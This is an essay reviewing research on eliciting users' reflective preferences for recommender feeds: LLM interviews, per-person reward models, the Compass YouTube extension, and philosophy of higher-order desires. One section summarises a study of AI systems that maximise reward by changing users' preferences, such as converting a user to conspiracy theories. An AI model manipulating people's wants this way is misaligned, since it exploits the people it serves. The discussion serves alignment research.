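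The extra detail made some feeds worse. One person had asked for Star Wars posts both times, but the interview feed contained some that had nothing to do with Star Wars. Too few posts met all the new conditions, and the minor conditions weakened the effect of the one that mattered. Other people found their interview feeds repetitive. The system judges each post separately, so it can't follow a request for balance or variety.

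An earlier version, tested on 102 people, had more trouble with this. Of those who did the interview, 40% preferred the new feed and 38% the first one. One participant had asked mainly for positive posts, but the interview produced a 170-word description that focused on high fashion. When the researchers showed people pairs of posts, though, the interview feed's order matched their choices 61% of the time, compared with 48% for the first feed. So using a description can improve the ranking of individual posts without producing a feed that people prefer. The researchers then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to suggest only kinds of post that commonly appear.

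All of this happened in a single session, and nobody has checked whether people would still want the interview feed a week later. They may also have recognised that feed and favoured it because they had worked on it.

### Turning a conversation into a scoring model

A person can also discuss particular examples and let the system work out the general rule. AI developers often train systems with a reward model, which scores behaviour by how far people would approve of it. Usually, one model learns from many people's pooled judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a separate model for each person from a guided dialogue:

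1. The system sorts possible behaviours into groups and shows the person a typical example from each.
2. The person says whether each example is, say, respectful, and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
4. The person responds, and can return to the examples if their view has changed.
5. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks for a verdict and an explanation.

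For the last step, it calculates uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(yes) − p(no)|

If the model gives one example a 0.9 probability of being respectful and a 0.1 probability of not being respectful, U is 0.2. If it gives another example probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so that example is better to ask about. Afterwards, a language model receives the whole conversation with each new case and predicts what the person would say.

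Blair and colleagues tested their method, which wasn't designed for feeds, on two tasks. In one, 21 people judged whether a character collecting apples among its neighbours' orchards in a simple computer world was being respectful. In the other, nine different people decided what a self-driving car should do in crashes where someone would be harmed either way. The researchers then compared the method's predictions with each person's own verdicts on new cases.

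| | Respect | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Guided dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on the person's own verdicts | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's verdicts | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50%. In both studies, the method did better with the dialogue than without it, though the crash study had only nine people, too few for a reliable estimate. The neural networks used 30 verdicts from each person, while the dialogue used four in the respect study and six in the crash study.

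Participants disagreed a lot about respect. They relied on twelve different features, and only one pair used exactly the same set, so pooling their verdicts was useless. In the crash cases, eight of the nine participants considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic law, so a network could learn from everyone at once. This suggests that a dialogue is most useful when people differ and each can give only a few answers. This is probably true of feeds, since platforms have plenty of clicks but very few considered answers from any one person.

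A third of the people in the first study went back to the examples after the system's suggestions, compared with one of the nine in the second. This fits the view that people construct some preferences and already have others.

If Tom rejected a clip about a singer's divorce in his video feed, the system could ask whether he objects to all gossip or only to cruel gossip. But videos are much harder to describe than moves on a six-by-six grid. The tests used GPT-3.5, which is now old, so a newer model might predict people's verdicts better.

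### Asking while people scroll

Both of these conversations take place before the person uses the result. *Compass*, by Barua, Wang and Zhang, describes a browser extension of the same name that asks questions while someone watches YouTube Shorts. The user creates a preference by entering a title, such as "learning Spanish", and choosing "see more" or "avoid". A language model expands each title into a rubric of up to five short points, which for Spanish might include grammar tips and everyday phrases.

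To prompt the user at the right moment, the extension has to identify what is in a video before the user reaches it. It has a little time to do this because YouTube loads a queue of upcoming videos in advance. The extension collects each video's title, tags and other details, along with three still images, and a language model uses them to write a description. The system then measures how similar the description is to each of the user's preferences.

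What happens next depends on the result:

- If a video clearly matches a "see more" preference, a small label appears, which the user can open to correct a mistake.
- If the similarity is close to the cut-off, Compass asks whether the user wants more videos like this one.
- If the user likes or dislikes a video, Compass may suggest a new preference based on it.

Every so often, the system also summarises what the user has been watching and how each preference has affected the feed. When the user marks a video as a good or bad example, the model rewrites the rubric, but it isn't allowed to change points the user wrote. If Tom asks for more videos like one about Mexican slang, the model might add a point about regional expressions that he hadn't thought to ask for.

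Compass has no access to YouTube's ranking formula, so it changes the feed from outside. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it searches for suitable ones, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm processes these plays and likes as if they were Tom's, and should start to recommend more Spanish. If that doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts a matching video when Tom swipes to the next one. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before he sees them.

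### Ten days with fifteen people

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven. The simpler version simulated viewing once for each new "see more" preference and removed unwanted videos. After that, people had to open a separate page to change a preference or realign the feed. Each participant did up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
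|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos matching an "avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The sample is tiny, so a few unusual people could have moved any of these averages. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth, and assigned them to the two versions alternately rather than at random. Most participants were under 25. The first three differences are still statistically significant, but the difference for unwanted videos is not.

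The 0.14 figure reflects one refinement by one person in the whole group. Compass users made 92 refinements. In 76 of these they marked a video as a good or bad example, and in only ten they edited the wording of a preference. So the prompts got people to correct the system much more often, but they usually did it by tapping.

The researchers counted a video as wanted if a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) matched it to one of the person's stated preferences, rather than asking people whether they had wanted each video. On a set of videos that participants labelled themselves, about 79% of the classifier's matches were correct, and it found 59% of the true matches. Compass's own rule may also explain much of the 49.3%. Participants across both groups created about seven "see more" preferences each. If Compass kept each preference at 6% of the feed without overlap, they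 would fill 42% of it.

The result shows that an outside tool can make YouTube show people much more of what they have asked for. It is weaker evidence that people were glad of the change. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but the study had so few participants that those differences could easily be chance.

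### Effort, forgetting and drift

An interview involves answering perhaps six to nine questions in one sitting, and someone has to decide to start it. Compass spreads its questions out, and users can ignore them. They swiped past 72% of its interactive prompts without responding, but when it asked about a video it was unsure of, they gave a usable answer about a third of the time. Kuaishou gets answers to fewer than 2% of its survey questions, but Compass users were volunteers who received $80, so a platform shouldn't expect as high a response rate.

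Prompts also help people remember to adjust their feeds. One person with the simpler version forgot it was there and called it "out of sight, out of mind". On average, people in that group realigned their feeds by hand fewer than twice, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well. Someone who has done a careful interview could just as easily forget to update their answers.

A feed drifts away from what someone asked for when its algorithm keeps learning from what they click. If Tom asks for Spanish lessons on Monday and watches forty gossip clips by Thursday, a ranking based on engagement has forty gossip views to learn from and only one request for Spanish. The feed built from the Bluesky interview avoids this because it ignores engagement, but the user's description of what they want can go out of date. Once Tom has mastered the basics, a feed for beginners will bore him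 even if it matches his instructions exactly.

Barua and colleagues built Compass partly to prevent drift, but their study didn't find any. With the simpler version, the share of wanted videos rose by about six percentage points per session, though it was still lower at the end than with Compass, where it started high and stayed about the same. The rise may have happened because one round of simulated viewing takes a while to have its full effect, or because people steered their feeds by watching what they had asked for. Five short sessions with a new tool are a weak test of whether old habits return, and a study lasting several months might find drift.

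What people say also depends on when they are asked. Before opening the app, Tom can consider what he wants from the next few months. Halfway through an evening of clips, he is more likely to consider the clip in front of him. Compass users mostly stated preferences about topics, such as restaurants in New York or a particular video game, and seldom about variety, pace or compulsive use. If Tom likes a clip about a film star's divorce, Compass may suggest a preference for more celebrity news. If he accepts with one tap, a passing interest becomes a lasting instruction, and the system will watch gossip clips on his behalf to carry it out. Asking during a session can also help, because when Tom dislikes a clip after seeing ten about gossip, that may be the best time to ask whether he wants fewer of them.

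An interview could establish what a user wants, and prompts could keep that account up to date. Popowski and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a system infers possible needs from a user's behaviour and then discusses them with the user. No one has yet compared such a combination with either method alone.

### When the suggestions become the answers

If people form preferences while answering, an interviewer who offers examples helps decide what they will want. Participants in the Bluesky study often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. In the study of respect, several people changed their definition after the system proposed features they hadn't considered. Preferences influenced in this way may or may not deserve the same weight as others, but a designer should at least know how strong the influence is.

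Leaving out the examples would make the interview less useful. The control group in the Bluesky study had only general instructions, and they struggled to think of anything to add. Popowski and colleagues therefore keep the suggestions and propose safeguards:

- Present suggestions as provisional, and let people revise earlier answers.
- Let people compare alternatives and react to real examples before the system acts on what they said.
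- Let people mark an answer as tentative or unsure, and give it less influence.
- Warn people when what they ask for hardly exists, and offer something close to it.

Their interviewer already does some of this. It tells people they don't need to have a preference, records how much each answer matters, and lets them correct the final description. But people can't revise the description after seeing the feed, which is when mistakes are easiest to notice. Pommeranz and colleagues recommend showing people's interests, their specific preferences and the resulting recommendations on the same screen, so that changing one immediately updates the others. For example, Tom might agree that his Spanish clips should be "light-hearted", then change his mind when he sees that this removes all the grammar lessons.

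These safeguards make it easier to undo an unwanted suggestion, but they don't measure how many suggestions people absorb without noticing. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning different examples to people with similar first requests. If people's feeds ended up matching the example they heard first, such as "practical tips" or "funny stories", the interview would be creating much of the preference it was meant to uncover. None of these three studies randomized the examples.

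The answer would matter more if a platform conducted the interview, because the platform could choose examples that produce the results it wants, as companies sometimes do with survey questions. If it asked Tom how he likes to relax and listed "celebrity stories" as the first example, he might well give that answer, and the platform could then truthfully report that he had asked for them.

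## How to tell what people value on reflection from what they want at the moment

A user's answer to an interviewer may be as hasty as a click, but some signs suggest that one want is more considered than another. The user may choose something in advance, restrict their own options to get it, be glad of it afterwards, or name it again when the question is reworded.

### Choosing in advance

When people choose for later, what they want at the moment should affect their choice less. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read et al., 1999) tested this with real choices between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films. People picked more highbrow films when they chose several at once, mostly for later, than when they chose one at a time.

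Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. Each customer had an ordered list of films, and whenever they returned a film, Quickflix sent the next one on the list. The list therefore recorded what people chose to watch later, while the order in which they returned films roughly showed what they had felt like watching.

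To tell the two kinds of film apart, the researchers asked 145 American volunteers to rate films on how much one *should* watch them, for their long-term benefits, and how much one would *want* to watch them, for immediate enjoyment. They subtracted the "want" rating from the "should" rating, then used genre, age and other features to estimate this score for every film in the catalogue.

Over four months and 101,545 rentals, customers kept high-scoring films longer. The researchers estimate that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers returned two films in the reverse of the order they had listed them 13.3% of the time when the higher-scoring film was first on their list, compared with 11.3% when the lower-scoring film was first.

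That difference is small, and it is weak evidence about any one customer. Only 55% of customers tended to keep high-scoring films longer, when chance alone would give about 50%. Some may also have kept a film longer because they were saving it until they were in the mood. Milkman and colleagues surveyed 121 people who had at some time watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented first. Of these, 31.4% gave that reason, though most (64.5%) said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came.

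Milkman and colleagues think procrastination explains more of the delay in returning serious films than moods do, because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, as if they were learning to control themselves. It fell by nearly two fifths for each standard deviation of extra rentals. But experienced customers could also have learned which serious films they would never be in the mood for, and returned those sooner.

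What people choose in advance can still depend on how they feel when they choose. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar than those who chose just after lunch, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. It isn't obvious whether the hungry workers or the full ones chose better.

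People also choose too much variety when they plan. Read and Loewenstein (1995) found in *Diversification Bias* that people pick a wider mix when they choose several things at once to consume later than when they choose each one just before consuming it. Someone filling a watchlist for the week might add a film about glaciers to balance the others and never feel like watching it.

### Limiting oneself

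A person who gives up an option in advance presumably expects to be tempted by it and would rather resist. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) had about 2,000 American adults install a phone app that recorded their screen time. About half of them, chosen at random, could also use it to set daily limits on other apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override a limit once they had reached it.

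Of the people given a tool to limit their own screen time, 78% set limits strict enough to affect them and kept those limits to the end of the study, though nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, people with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) on social media, YouTube and web browsers than people without it. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

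In a separate part of the experiment, people earned $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. Several weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps less, which suggests that use is partly habit. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use.

Participants varied widely around that average. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also says that the limits would probably have had a smaller effect if the surveys hadn't guided people through setting them to match their stated ideals. So setting a limit was partly another way of stating an ideal, though people then had to live with the limit.

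Sometimes people accept restrictions that make no sense as self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second. Some may have wanted to please the researchers or misunderstood the offer. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for twelve weeks, rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once, and that people who used the limits also tended to show other signs of wanting to cut down.

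Even a sincere time limit may not help a recommender system rank videos. If Tom limits himself to half an hour of YouTube, he wants less YouTube, but he hasn't said whether that half hour should contain gossip or Spanish lessons. A limit on gossip alone would be more informative.

### Looking back

People can also judge their choices afterwards, when they know more. Allcott and colleagues asked participants about their phone use over the previous three weeks. More than half said they had used their phones too much. About 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wouldn't have changed it at all. A platform could ask users the same about gossip clips they had watched.

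But people remember experiences selectively. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), 32 people rated their feelings while watching pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, then judged each clip as a whole. Their overall judgements largely ignored how long the clips had lasted. If people judge their evenings the same way, Tom might rate two hours of gossip about the same as twenty minutes, even though the lost time is what he minds.

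Regret also depends on what people imagine they missed. If Tom has never seen a good Spanish lesson, he won't regret missing one. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the problem as a dialogue between executives at an imaginary company that guides people's lives. When one proposes minimising regret, the company's ethicist objects that people might have regretted the alternative even more, and that people without regrets may just not appreciate what they could have had.

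### Asking again in other words

A considered preference should survive a change of wording, but many preferences don't. Infante and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known experiment on coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said how much money they would sell it for, and others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

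A platform could ask Tom what he wants more of, and a month later ask what he would give up to make room for it. If he mentions Spanish both times, his answer deserves more weight. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which people gave more stable and revealing answers when asked to consider trade-offs.

However, a man who tells every survey that he loves opera may be keeping up an image, and a woman who asks for political news in May and less of it in June may have learned something about herself. When two answers conflict, the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. The mug experiment, for example, doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

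### Why people's answers mislead

People like to look good to themselves as well as to others. Even in an anonymous survey, Tom may say "Spanish" because he likes to think of himself as someone who learns languages.

People also give up nothing by answering a question, so they can ask for more documentaries without spending an hour and a half watching one. Questions that make people give something up are harder to answer carelessly, which is an advantage of the ten coins in Kim and colleagues' study. Allcott and colleagues went further by having people choose between a fixed payment and the bonus for cutting their use. Of these participants, 24% said they valued the bonus more highly because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

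People also tend to answer questionnaires when they have time and energy, and they may forget how much they need rest when they're tired. The workers who ordered snacks after lunch may have made a similar mistake about hunger. People can predict some things about themselves quite well. For example, Allcott and colleagues' control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%. But a question such as "What would you like to watch?" doesn't specify when the person will be watching or what sort of day they will have had.

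### A tired nurse

Suppose a nurse called Joan tells a streaming service that she wants documentaries, then watches comedies after nearly every shift. These are invented results from putting her through the tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing in advance, on a day off | She lists four documentaries and one comedy for the week |
| Choosing in advance, after a shift | She lists one documentary and four comedies |
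| Limiting herself | She refuses to block comedies but has the service stop at eleven |
| Looking back the next morning | She is glad of the first two episodes and regrets the third |
| Asking again | She wants "more documentaries" in general but "something funny" after work |

The results together suggest that Joan wants documentaries when she is rested, comedy when she is tired, and enough sleep in either case. If the service had used only the first test, it would have concluded that she really wants documentaries and that comedy is a weakness.

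Now suppose she works four days a week. On work nights, she values a documentary at 2 and a comedy at 6. On nights off, she values a documentary at 8 and a comedy at 5.

| What the service recommends | Four work nights | Three nights off | Week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always documentaries | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Always comedies | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Comedies on work nights, documentaries otherwise | 24 | 24 | 48 |

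Following her first answer literally would serve her worse than following her clicks. The best policy requires knowing when she is working, which the service could find out by asking her one more question.

Some cases are less clear. Joan might block comedies on Sunday, be furious about the block on Monday night, and be grateful for it again on Tuesday morning. More tests would only confirm that she is divided. To decide what to show her on Monday night, the service would need some view of which of her wants should take priority.

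### Which want has authority

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch a comedy, from second-order desires, which are about what one wants to want. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's account to feeds. In this account, people's will is their own when they act on desires they endorse; otherwise they are estranged from themselves. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would much rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. On this view, current recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

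In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. Joan might want to want documentaries because her brother-in-law makes her feel stupid, and it's hard to see why that second-order desire should outrank her wish to laugh. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by deciding to identify with a desire, and that such decisions help make them who they are.

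Watson thought that authority came from what a person values, meaning what they judge worthwhile, rather than what merely moves them. He later acknowledged that this view has a difficulty too, since people can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun, even if they don't consider it best. Tom might cheerfully admit that gossip is worthless and still stand by his decision to watch it.

Other philosophers consider what people would want if they were better informed. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. The difference matters for recommendations because a fully informed Joan would already know what was in every documentary and might be bored by them all, but she could still advise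 the actual Joan to watch one.

A service could apply this idea modestly by reminding Joan how she felt after similar evenings and then asking what she wants. Lyngs and colleagues quote a practical version of the standard from research on decision support, which counts an outcome as good if the person would be satisfied with it in retrospect, once they had the most relevant knowledge and experience. If a company claimed to know what a fully informed Joan would want instead of asking her, nobody could check the claim, and the company could use it to justify almost anything.

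### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante and colleagues doubt that better reasoning would always reveal a hidden preference. They criticize an approach in economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In an influential version by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, this is what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

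Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who picks cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is identical to Joe except that he has all the powers on Sunstein and Thaler's list. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever one catches his eye, and his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

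The order of items in a feed can influence what people choose. If Tom watches whichever comes first, a Spanish lesson or gossip, he may have no settled preference between them for the platform to uncover.

People can become more consistent by reflecting, but they may have several ways to do so. Infante and colleagues discuss a case in which the statistician Leonard Savage caught himself violating his own theory of rational choice. He had preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. To check his reasoning, he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

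| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, the last column is the same for both gambles, so only the first eleven tickets matter. For those tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4. Savage decided that he preferred the certain $500,000 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. His theory required him to change one of his two preferences, but he could have been just as consistent by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

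Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing would surely rather pay less. Falling for clickbait is a similar mistake, but Tom's choice to watch a gossip clip is not, because he knows exactly what he will get.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* replies that economists can defend reconstructing people's preferences without supposing that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside. The defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the odd assumption about psychology, but if Joan's wants could fit together in several ways, a recommender would still need a way to choose among them.

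These theories would lead a streaming service to treat Joan differently:

| View | What the service would ask | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which of your wants do you want to act on? | Favour films that match the wants she identifies with |
| Watson (1975) | What do you think is worth watching? | Favour those films, even if other films attract her more |
| Brandt and Railton | What would you choose, or advise yourself to choose, if you knew how the evening would go? | Inform her first, then follow her answer |
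| Infante and colleagues | Which options do you want to have? | Offer both kinds of film and make switching easy |

The last row draws on Sugden's "opportunity criterion", under which an analyst values people's opportunities to choose without trying to infer the preferences behind their choices. Infante and colleagues would also let an analyst fit a consistent model to someone's inconsistent answers, as long as the analyst treats it as a useful simplification and not as the person's true preferences. Since a ranking formula has to produce some order, fitting such a model may be the most accurate description of what a recommender can do.

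### Wants that change

So far, Joan's wants have existed independently of the service. But a feed can create the preference it then satisfies. Months of gossip, for example, might make Tom fonder of it. A questionnaire can also create preferences. Brown suggests that the lawyer's frustration might have begun only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. An interviewer's examples can have a similar effect.

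Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a system that can change how people judge its actions. In their main example, a man called Bob initially objects to conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. Seeing it converts him, and from then on each one scores 100. If the system judges every step by what Bob wants at that moment, and leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for n steps gives:

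total = −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

From the third step onwards, converting Bob is the best policy. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that learn to maximise total engagement over time have much the same objective, because each click comes from the person as they are when they click. They prove more generally that, in simple cases where a person can change only once, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person could ever be.

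Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, pays off immediately, and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may gain by changing them |
| The person at the end | The system can manipulate them into approving |
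| The person at the start | They may be stuck with wants they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system can't help them to do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
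| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Under the criterion in the last row, a policy must be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every possible version of the person. That would protect Bob, but it might also rule out a feed that got Tom to enjoy Spanish, if some version of him would have preferred to be left alone.

Following someone's original wishes can go wrong even without manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an assistant encouraged him to become one, he would dislike the life, but an assistant that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him.

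Relying on people's later judgement means deciding how much later. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* assesses a whole course of events by whether the person endorses it at a chosen end date, and acknowledges that the result depends on the date. For example, Tom might resent his Spanish lessons in March, when he is struggling with the subjunctive, but be delighted with them on holiday in August. The paper mentions two alternatives, requiring endorsement over a period or giving later regret less weight.

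A person's later approval seems more trustworthy if they know how the feed changed them, have recently tried the alternative, and could easily go back. It also matters whether the change depended on false beliefs. Someone who comes to love opera after a month of hearing it and someone who comes to love conspiracy theories might approve of the change equally strongly, and the two cases could look identical in a formal model. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the same influence can seem welcome when the example is retold with a different story. A platform therefore can't judge this approval from satisfaction scores alone, and also has to consider what it showed people and whether it was true.

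### Respecting people's standards or imposing an image

Sunstein and Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable, because any arrangement of a cafeteria counter affects what people eat. The same is true of a feed, where something has to come first. They recommend arranging the counter so that people are better off "as judged by themselves". By that standard, a company that ranks Tom's feed by his ideals treats him with more respect than one that exploits his weakness for gossip, and it can use his idea of the good life instead of needing its own.

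The opposing argument is that the company is using the version of himself that Tom presents to a questioner. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, a libertarian executive calls it disrespectful to override what people want now for the sake of an inferred ideal, and says that sometimes people just want to indulge. Infante and colleagues make a comparison with a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting something pleasant. Joan isn't mistaken either when she wants to laugh after a twelve-hour shift.

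Other people's standards can also be mistaken for the user's own. In Milkman and colleagues' study, the ratings of what people "should" watch came from the 145 American volunteers rather than from the Australians renting the films. On a scale from −6 to 6, being a documentary raised a film's estimated score by 1.9 points and being a comedy lowered it by 0.8. Using the volunteers' ratings was reasonable for studying averages, but a streaming service that used such scores to improve Joan's evenings would be imposing strangers' standards on her.

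How a feed promotes someone's ideals also matters. Infante and colleagues discuss Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's contrast between rational persuasion and influence that exploits flaws in people's decision-making. If a platform puts a Spanish lesson first without explanation, it relies on Tom's tendency to watch whatever comes up. Adding a note that he asked for Spanish in January, with a button to skip the lesson, lets him reconsider.

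I'd be wary of any rule that always favoured ideals.

Ranking by a user's ideals is easiest to defend when those ideals are specific, have passed more than one of the tests above, and are easy for the user to overrule. The weakest basis for it is an ideal that a company has inferred from a single "yes" to a question about whether learning matters.

### Letting users set the balance

A platform could let Tom decide with a slider from 0 (whatever appeals to him now) to 1 (his stated ideals). One of the imaginary executives similarly suggests that the company help people reflect and then let them set their own nudges. Brown also favours feeds that people can control and understand, partly because unexplained recommendations may lead people to false conclusions about themselves.

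Tom's slider setting can change from one moment to the next, just like the preferences it balances. He might set it to 0.8 on Sunday morning and 0.2 on Tuesday night, and the platform would need a rule for which setting counts. It could let Tom choose that rule too, but he might choose differently on Sunday and on Tuesday, much as Watson's objection leads from second-order desires to third-order ones.

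In practice a designer has to settle on a rule. One option is to copy the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' study and have each change to the setting take effect the next day, so that Tom would always be choosing in advance. This favours what Tom plans over what he wants when he is tired, so the platform could add a "not tonight" button that suspends the setting until morning. Joan could set the slider high for nights off and low for work nights, and still use the button to get a comedy on a bad Saturday.

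If she pressed "not tonight" once a month, the setting would probably suit her. If she pressed it every night, she might have set the slider too high, or the button might be too tempting. The service couldn't tell which from her behaviour alone, so it would have to ask her again, preferably once when she was rested and once after a shift.

Most people would never touch the slider, so the company's default would set the balance for them. To choose a default, the company could randomly give new users different settings, let them try a second one after a few weeks, and then ask which they wanted to keep.
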